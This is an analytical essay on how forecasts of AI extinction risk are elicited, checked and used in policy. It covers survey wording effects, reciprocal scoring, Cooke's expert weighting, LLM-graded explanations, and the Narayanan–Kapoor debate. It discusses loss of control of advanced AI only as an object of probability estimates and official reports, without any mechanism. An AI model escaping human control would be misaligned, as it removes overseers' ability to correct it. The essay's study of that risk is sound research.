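The medians don't add up, even though each person's row does. The medians from the 2022 tournament still pass the simplest test, that extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI alone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts' median chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, and each figure is higher than the same group's median for AI alone.

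The announcement also reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This doesn't violate any rule of probability, and the three risks may have a common cause, such as governments that handle dangerous technology badly. But the same pattern would appear if people were expressing general pessimism and had little separate evidence about each danger.

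### The same question in different words

A second way to check consistency is to reword a question without changing its meaning. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave random subsets of them different wordings of the same question (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| What differed | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | Every task: 50% chance by 2047 | Every occupation: 50% chance by 2116 |
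| What the question fixed, for the "every task" milestone | Probabilities, asking for years: 50% chance in 17 years | Years, asking for probabilities: 50% chance in 34 years |
| What causes extinction or similar disempowerment | "Future AI advances": median 5% | Human inability to control advanced AI: median 10% |

The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also large in other surveys. It was 104 years in the 2022 survey, and Alexander gives dates of 2061 and 2138 for the 2016 survey, a gap of 77 years.

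Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced such different dates. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have been imagining when employers would adopt the machines, although the survey told them to think only about feasibility. Even if these explanations are right, quoting just one of the dates is still a problem, because asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date by about five times as much as the 13 years it moved for tasks between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

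The discrepancy in the second row of the table is harder to justify, because both versions of the question describe the same milestone. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. Each set of answers describes a curve of probability over time, and the two curves should match. But the date by which the second group gave the milestone a 50% chance was twice as far away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey gave them equal weight. The well-known date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that decision. The first version alone would have given about 2040, and the second about 2057.

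On extinction, the differences were smaller, but one was logically inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the 661 people asked about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 asked the broader question. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and in 2022 the median was also higher for the control question, at 10% compared with 5%. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably brought dangers to mind that the general wording did not.

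Another 655 people answered the broader question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. Their median was again 5%, and their mean was 14.4%. Giving the same median for both questions is logically consistent. It may mean that researchers expect most of the danger within a century, or that they paid little attention to the time limit.

The survey contains a better test of individual consistency, because nearly everyone also answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. On average, they gave extremely bad outcomes 9%. Largely the same people gave extinction or disempowerment about 16.6% when averaged over the three extinction wordings, making it nearly twice as likely as a category that ought to include it. Some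 of them may not consider disempowerment extremely bad, and others may think AI could cause extinction before it can do every task. But having to make the percentages add up to 100 may well have lowered the 9% figure. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians (5% or 10% on every version) but less so for the means.

### From 5% to one in 15 million

The format of the question had a far greater effect in a study of the general public. For their 2023 report on the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey drawn from the same sample, they first gave examples of low-probability events and then asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues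 describe the difference for AI as nearly six orders of magnitude, so that median must have fallen from 2% to something like one in tens of millions.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. The low-probability examples may have pulled the answers down. Alternatively, people may associate percentages with everyday uncertainties, such as elections, and "1 in X" with lotteries. A commenter on the announcement suggested separating the two effects by pairing percentages with rare events (a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning) and odds with common ones (a 1 in 6 chance that a die lands on five).

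It is also unclear how far the effect extends to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was probably weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If a change of format lowered the experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude, their 3% for AI would become 3 in a million.

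In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so examples of rare events seem unlikely to make their estimates fall sharply. This is weak evidence, because people who were already worried may have thought more about the risk, and a high estimate isn't necessarily a stable one. The direct test would be to randomly assign half of a sample of experts to each format.

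A person can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Someone who gives 0% to every catastrophe is consistent, and so is someone who calculates every answer from the same mistaken model. Failing a check is more informative. If an estimate changes a thousandfold with the format of the question, we can learn little from its size about the risk, although the person may still be right that one danger is greater than another.

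### Predicting what the other panel will say

Reciprocal scoring is a way to pay people for effort on questions that have no available answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two independent groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize increases as the squared error of that prediction decreases.

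The idea resembles the beauty contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which players win by guessing which faces the other players will choose. According to *Mantic Monday 11/15*, it could still encourage accuracy rather than conformity, because if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

Karger and colleagues use an imaginary game to show when rewarding agreement encourages careful forecasts. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all of them answer 0, nobody gains by switching, so that outcome is stable. The same is true if they all answer 100 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least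 one player, Anna, always does the serious modelling, they can only match her by doing it too.

This result also depends on everyone believing that serious work will lead the others to the same answer. That is plausible for the number of deaths in a well-studied epidemic, but much less so for AI risk, which experts and superforecasters argued about for four months in the 2022 tournament and still disagreed on widely. A participant asked to predict the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI should have answered about 0.4%, and one asked to predict the experts' median should have answered about 3%. Both answers would be correct under the scoring rule, whatever the participants themselves believed about AI.

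In the method's one randomised test, Karger and colleagues assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. The questions had answers, so the researchers could check all three groups' forecasts. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were statistically indistinguishable from those under ordinary scoring, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. This is good evidence that payment under reciprocal scoring makes people work as hard as a conventional prize does, at least on questions where effort improves accuracy. It can't show that forecasts are accurate when there is no answer to compare them with.

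### Policies nobody can rerun

In a second study, panels of superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The method solves a problem with comparing forecasts of deaths with and without a policy. Governments are more likely to impose a mask mandate when an epidemic is severe, so the difference between the two forecasts would reflect the epidemic's severity as well as the mandate's effect.

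An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a wave is equally likely to be severe, with 400,000 deaths, or mild, with 100,000. A mandate would prevent 10% of the deaths in either case. The government imposes one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones.

| | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| If the government later decides to impose a mandate | 306,000 |
| If the government later decides against one | 160,000 |
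| If a mandate begins at once, whatever the wave | 225,000 |
| If there is never a mandate, whatever the wave | 250,000 |

The first two forecasts are correct, yet they make the mandate seem to cause deaths. To avoid this, Karger and colleagues asked for one forecast without the policy and another that assumed the policy began immediately, with everything else unchanged at first. At most one of those situations can happen, so the difference between the forecasts can't be scored against an outcome, but it can be scored against the other panel's median. Comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe "if governments pause AI" and "if they don't" can mislead in the same way, because a pause is more likely after a frightening incident.

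The forecasters converged on a ranking of the policies. Karger and colleagues say the ranking stands up to scrutiny even with hindsight, but this is a judgement about its plausibility. Their paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

### The error that everyone shares

Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 10% and both panels have a median of 1%. Everyone who answers 1% gets a perfect score. A forecaster who correctly reports 10% gets a squared error of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081, and would have scored better by answering 1%. The scores would be the same if the true risk were 1%, so reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both panels share.

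Karger and colleagues argue that on panels of people with strong track records, nobody has a reason to expect biased answers from the others, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. For AI risk, this argument assumes that calibration on those subjects carries over, which still needs to be shown.

The proposed remedy for private information has a similar gap. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a reader who finds it can't move the team's median without persuading much of the team, and persuasion rarely worked in the 2022 tournament.

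Squared distance also works poorly for very small probabilities. If the other panel's median is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who writes 1 in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of ten but has a squared error of less than one in a million. Comparing the logarithms of the two probabilities would give such errors more weight.

In a later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues proposed using this kind of scoring alongside ordinary accuracy. They wanted forecasters to predict each other's judgements of long-range scenarios, and also of how revealing a question is, how insightful an explanation is and how much a policy would reduce the risk. The tournament did part of this by awarding prizes for reasoning and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

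The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But accuracy on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 had no clear link with risk estimates. The first result may reflect who took part. More than half the participants were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates. People often assume that others think as they do, so participants with low estimates could have predicted others' views well without being especially shrewd, because their own views were typical of the group.

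The choice of panel can therefore determine the answer. A commenter on the announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with strong results, gives higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was one of very few examples, and that they had noticed it partly because their own estimates were high. But if panels with good records disagree, accurately predicting one panel's estimate won't show which panel is right.

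### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model, a method from engineering risk analysis, weights experts by their performance on "seed" questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions or soon will, and the expert does not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that the truth has, in the expert's judgment, a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

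The calibration score measures how closely the share of true values in each of the expert's intervals matches the expected share. For example, an expert might answer 20 seed questions and have a quarter of the true values fall in each interval.

| Interval | Expected share (p) | Observed share (s) | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 5% | 25% | 0.402 |
| Low to middle | 45% | 25% | −0.147 |
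| Middle to high | 45% | 25% | −0.147 |
| Above the high value | 5% | 25% | 0.402 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.511 |

The test statistic is twice the number of questions times the total:

2 × 20 × 0.511 ≈ 20.4.

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. Calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 0.00014 here. This expert was badly overconfident, since ten of the 20 true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges and only about two should have. An expert with two true values below the ranges, eight between the lower end and the median, eight between the median and the upper end, and two above would score 0.62. Counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 would score 1. The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation with so few questions, but a more exact calculation would still give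 the first expert a very low score.

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which compares the expert's distribution with an uninformative one, often a uniform spread over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. For a quantity between 0 and 100, low, middle and high values of 40, 50 and 60 give an information score of 1.15, while the wider values of 10, 50 and 90 give 0.04.

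The weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score. If the overconfident expert always gave ranges as narrow as 40 to 60, and the expert with a calibration score of 0.62 always gave ranges as wide as 10 to 90, their weights would be in the ratio

(0.00014 × 1.15) : (0.62 × 0.04), or about 1 to 140.

Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who score below it. Narrow ranges therefore help only experts who are reasonably well calibrated.

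### Do the weights help on new questions?

If an analyst uses 20 questions to set the weights, the weighted forecasts will naturally do well on those same 20. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the weighted forecasts showed no clear advantage over a simple average on questions the analyst hadn't used to set the weights. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 later studies, repeatedly setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 26 studies. That is a respectable result, although Cooke was assessing his own method. The test questions also came from the same studies as the questions used to set the weights, so they may resemble those questions more closely than the real targets do.

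For AI risk, the main difficulty is finding seed questions that resemble the question of interest. An analyst who used the 2022 tournament's AI benchmarks as seed questions would give the experts more weight, while one who used its questions on climate technology would favour the superforecasters. Neither set is about the danger itself. The model is also hard to apply to extinction, because it relies on ranges for measurable quantities. It would better suit intermediate quantities, such as the number of serious AI incidents in a year.

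Cooke's model has had little influence on AI forecasting. The surveys by Grace and colleagues weight every respondent's distribution equally, and the tournament's headline figures are plain medians. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked specialists to propose and rate methods for the field. Their list of 29 methods includes expert elicitation, calibration training and combining expert opinion, but not Cooke's model.

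Of all the research questions they rated, the same specialists gave the highest importance score to validating AI forecasts with historical data or near-term progress, an average of 4.62 out of 5 from eight people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it an open question whether near-term progress can validate longer-range forecasts before their outcomes are known. They suggest following a group of forecasters for years to see whether calibration over short periods predicts calibration over long ones. Until someone has done that, using seed questions to weight forecasts about events decades away relies on the untested assumption that it does.

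### Scoring the explanation

An expert who gives a probability often gives reasons too, and a reviewer can grade the reasons immediately. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such grades predict accuracy. They used a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities, often with a written explanation, for events whose outcomes are now known.

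The researchers described 60 patterns of reasoning, which they call explanation quality markers, and predicted in advance how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected forecasts to be more accurate when the explanation showed "Statistical Reasoning", which means deriving a base rate from past cases, and less accurate when it showed "Simplification Bias", which means oversimplifying a complex situation. The language model GPT-4o read each question, forecast and explanation and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). LASSO, a statistical method that drops predictors that add little, then combined these into a single score. Scoring all 55,463 explanations cost about $400.

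Karvetski and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it did better than the median of the 11 forecasts before it. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by average performance over a season, and included only forecasters who had explained their forecasts on at least ten questions. They also compared the marks with older text-analysis software and with human ratings, and applied the marking method without retraining to a newer study whose questions resolved in 2025.

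| Data | Method | Correlation with accuracy, per forecast | Per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 tournament | Quality markers | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 2011–2015 tournament | Older software | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Explanations with human ratings, final season | Quality markers | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Explanations with human ratings, final season | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Newer study | Quality markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
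| Newer study | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

With a correlation of 0.19, the marks given to explanations account for under 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts. With a correlation of 0.51, they account for about 26% of the variation between forecasters. The second figure is higher mainly because luck averages out over many questions. The marks are therefore useful for judging a person who has explained many forecasts, but very little can be concluded from the mark for a single explanation.

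Marking forecasts on their reasoning is also better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. Among the third of forecasts with the lowest marks, accuracy rose steeply with the mark, but in the other two-thirds it hardly rose at all. For a single forecast, the worst signs were extreme confidence and searching only for confirming evidence, and the best sign was an explanation that matched the probability. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, when known, predicted accuracy in the next season better than the markers did (0.70 against 0.55).

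### What human readers reward

The human raters were forecasters in the same tournament, and they rated how useful each explanation was on a five-point scale. They mostly favored the right features, such as facts and concrete reasoning, but gave far too much weight to length. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at 0.62 with its rating and −0.03 with its accuracy. Extreme confidence lowered predicted accuracy more than any other pattern in the statistical model, but it hardly affected the ratings. The raters also agreed poorly with each other (kappa = 0.24).

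The comparison was not quite fair to the humans, who saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The most valuable pattern was whether the forecast matched its explanation, which a rater can't judge without seeing the forecast. In the newer study, where people rated how helpful an explanation was for updating their own forecasts, the raters did slightly better than the markers on individual forecasts. Their ratings again correlated strongly with the explanation's length, at 0.53. Karvetski and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people overvalue long explanations, but weaker evidence that a language model is always the better judge.

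The researchers dealt well with the serious doubt that GPT-4o might have remembered how events of 2011 to 2015 turned out and scored the explanations accordingly. The outcomes in the newer study came after the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it can't have remembered them, and the correlations there were only a little lower. The scores were less robust to a change in scoring method. When the model scored each pattern separately instead of all 60 together, only 59.6% of its scores stayed the same.

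The markers also measure what people write, which may not reflect how they reached their forecast. People sometimes have good reasons that are hard to put into words, or make up justifications afterwards. If reviewers used the markers to choose whom to trust, experts could learn to mention base rates and avoid sounding certain without forecasting any better.

### From six-party talks to extinction

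On 20 December 2013, a forecaster in the tournament gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. The forecaster explained that time was running out and Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. This is sound reasoning for a question with 11 days left. It relies on a deadline, the recent behaviour of known people and the fact that diplomatic deadlocks usually last longer than a week.

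An argument about extinction by 2100 can't use any of these. The statistical model learned its weight for each pattern from questions that were open for weeks or months, and those weights may be different, or even reversed, for a new technology over 75 years. One pattern, "Inside View", counts against forecasters who analyse a situation without considering past events or precedents. This is sensible for elections and treaties, but the main dispute about AI is often which precedents apply, if any, so the marker could penalise a writer for taking a position in that dispute.

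The tournament's explanations also differ from published arguments about AI risk. Half had 35 words or fewer, and the markers were best at identifying the weakest. Experts who publish long arguments, on either side, rarely give reasons as weak as "I just have a feeling", so most of their work would probably score in the range where a higher mark meant little extra accuracy. Two careful essays could both score well even if one put the risk at 0.1% and the other at 50%.

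Researchers could narrow this gap by scoring the explanations participants wrote for the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, since some of those questions have now resolved. A good result would show that the markers work for forecasts of AI progress over about three years, but not that they work for forecasts of the danger of advanced AI.

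## Whether unverified risk probabilities should inform policy

Consistent answers and well-argued explanations can't show that an estimate of extinction risk is right, and governments can't wait until 2100 to find out. They have to set AI policy either with unverified estimates or without them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should do without them.

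### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to these forecasts as research, or to companies and individuals using them. Their argument is about governments, and it has six steps:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with the frequency of similar events in the past, with a reliable model, or by judgement.
2. No past events are similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
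3. Nobody has an accepted model of how it would happen.
4. That leaves judgement, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging rare, unprecedented events.
5. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs they could reasonably reject.
6. Governments therefore shouldn't base costly policies, such as restricting AI development, on these numbers.

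The judgements also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

### Declining to give a number

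Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has some view of the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", but a reader can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion. An official who refuses to name a figure still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and each level of spending makes sense only for some levels of risk.

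Hickman uses an example to show how numbers can expose a disagreement. One person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

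The example also contains a mistake. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a risk of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the first person's total. This helps her case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "more worried" instead of giving numbers.

People can still misunderstand each other when they state risks as numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that they also have a rough figure in mind, around 0.015%.

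Hickman also argues that people can hold forecasters to account when they give numbers. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while news outlets were still publishing contradictory predictions. That is a good record, but people could check the forecast by a set date. They can hold forecasters of extinction to account only for their other forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

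### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A car insurer might use all drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using different data might change the insurer's estimate by about 20%. The choice is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and helped organise the 2022 tournament, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

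People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these provides evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. One reader of their essay proposed a comparison to encounters between societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs.

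Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the problem is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. A forecaster could therefore use several and state the weight given to each. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be like the arrival of a much more powerful society, that 20% of such encounters destroy the weaker side, and that the risk is otherwise close to zero. The estimate is then 2%, but it falls to 0.2% if the 10% becomes 1%. Historical evidence could at best supply the 20%, and the 10% weight would still be a judgement. This method makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but it doesn't make the estimate much more reliable.

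### Risks without a good model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept one estimate of extinction risk, that from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Models of AI rest on much weaker assumptions. One, for example, is that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, and it doesn't address loss of control.

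Even a large dataset may not be enough to estimate extinction risk reliably. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The number of deaths followed a power law, a pattern in which larger attacks are rarer. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next fifty years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude, the extrapolation covers another seven, and a slight bend in the extrapolated line could make the answer a thousand times smaller. Asteroid risk is also hard to estimate, because nobody can reliably predict whether people would manage to deflect an asteroid.

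Other dangers besides AI also lack a good model of their worst case. Governments make policy on terrorism without knowing the chance that it will kill everyone, but they can usually justify those policies by pointing to the smaller attacks that happen every year. AI policies that can be justified by smaller harms already happening, such as rules against AI-assisted fraud, don't need an extinction estimate either.

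### How many events it takes to tell 1% from 0.1%

The fourth step combines two claims, that nobody can measure skill on rare events and that nobody can measure it on unprecedented ones. Arithmetic can test the first. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Every time an event fails to happen, the odds shift towards the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To reach a likelihood ratio of 20, the number of events n has to satisfy

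(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331.

All 331 events must fail to happen. The chance of that is about 72% if each event has a true probability of 0.1%, and about 3.6% if each has a true probability of 1%. A single event that did happen would favour the 1% forecast by 10 to 1, cancelling out the evidence from about 254 that didn't.

| Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Events needed, none of which happens |
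|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | About 25 |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 331 |
| 1% | One in a million | About 298 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | About 3,327 |

These are large numbers, but a forecasting platform could collect them by asking hundreds of questions about unlikely events, such as whether a particular head of government will die in office this month.

The events must also be comparable. Each forecaster must give every event the same probability, and the outcomes must be independent. If the events came in groups of ten that always happened or failed together, the test would need about 3,310 events. They must also resolve while there is still someone to check. Most importantly, a forecaster who exaggerates these risks must exaggerate the risk from AI in the same way. Someone could be wrong about heads of government and right about AI, so choosing the test questions raises the reference-class problem again.

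Narayanan and Kapoor reach much larger numbers with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F would have a 95% chance of outscoring G only after each had made on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, or a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration from a track record.

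Most of that difficulty arises because F and G forecast different sets of events, so luck with the questions hides the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, where the two forecasters differ. Skill on rare events is therefore hard to measure, but it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for unprecedented events. They say that an excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

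### Why the estimates are so far apart

In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Titotal gives eight reasons for such ranges, including that people make up numbers when they don't know and that the available data provide little information about extreme cases. Probabilities also have no natural limits. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is well above ten thousand and below a billion or so, but a guess about the chance of extinction can be wrong by a factor of a million.

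Other reasons concern how people reason:

- Humility can inflate an estimate. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give 5% for a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years because a lower number seems overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.
- Splitting an event into stages can make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, partly by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. The stages were probably correlated, so a candidate who survived one was likelier to survive the next.
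- Groups copy each other. If a prominent thinker says 5%, others may start from that figure, until 5% seems like the moderate position.

The remaining reasons are anchoring, in which the format of a question raises or lowers people's answers, and familiar biases. People may overestimate dangers they have seen in films, or underestimate dangers because they expect life to go on as usual.

Errors in these estimates push in both directions, so a wide spread doesn't show that the high estimates are the wrong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors make the risk look larger. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss reasons for underestimation, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who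 want restrictions. That political principle doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

They also argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to report the higher end of their range. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Scoring rules reward reporting the average, about 2.8%, which is well above the middle of the range. But 2.8% is also the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

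### Policies for a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address the danger from AI with policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction.

A commenter on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The commenter also thought policies should do good on balance whether the risk is high or low.

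An example with invented numbers shows how much this second test matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 units. Requiring companies to report incidents costs 1 unit, brings 2 units of everyday benefits and removes 5% of the risk. Halting development costs 500 units and removes 50% of the risk. The table shows the net benefit of each policy.

| Risk of catastrophe | Incident reporting | Halting development |
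|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5 | −495 |
| 0.1% | 6 | −450 |
| 1% | 51 | 0 |
| 10% | 501 | 4,500 |

Incident reporting is worthwhile at every level of risk, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But a government that has to choose between incident reporting and a halt should prefer the halt if the risk is above about 1.1%. If it chooses incident reporting, it is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if it never states an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the assumption that a halt reduces the risk at all. If a halt increases the risk, it is the worse choice at every level of risk, so the decision depends on the policy's effect as well as the size of the danger.

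They also warn against multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation justifies belief in God. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000, so a hundredfold error in the probability could change almost any decision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues instead that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. This principle, which also underlies insurance, is a good reason to take small risks seriously, but a government can't work out how much to spend on them without some estimate of how small they are.

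The fifth step, about justification, also supports arguments both for and against restrictions. One person may reasonably reject a restriction based on a speculative danger, while another may reasonably object to a company exposing them to that danger. One reader compared the estimates to a hypothetical warning from many national-security specialists of a 5% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in the coming year. Officials would ask for the reasons behind the warning, but they wouldn't ignore it just because it lacked a formula.

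### What official bodies did with expert probabilities

Official reports in 2025 and 2026 mostly described the disagreement in words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It gives no probability for this. It describes some experts as finding loss of control implausible and others as thinking it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also listed a separate group who thought it likely to happen. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), stated that expert opinion could offer some guidance where research was scarce, but that it "cannot replace research".

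Bengio and colleagues use numerical forecasts for nearer-term, more measurable questions. They report that AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, compared with 8% among superforecasters. They also cite a forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. But they present four scenarios for AI's general progress by 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration, and call them all plausible without saying how likely each is.

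This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended, since they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Kapoor was in the report's writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%, was also a senior adviser. A group with such different views might have struggled to agree on a number anyway. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

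*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes the lack of agreement on how likely loss of control is. It proposes a narrower use of probability, trying to estimate the chance of success for each of the most promising methods of controlling AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

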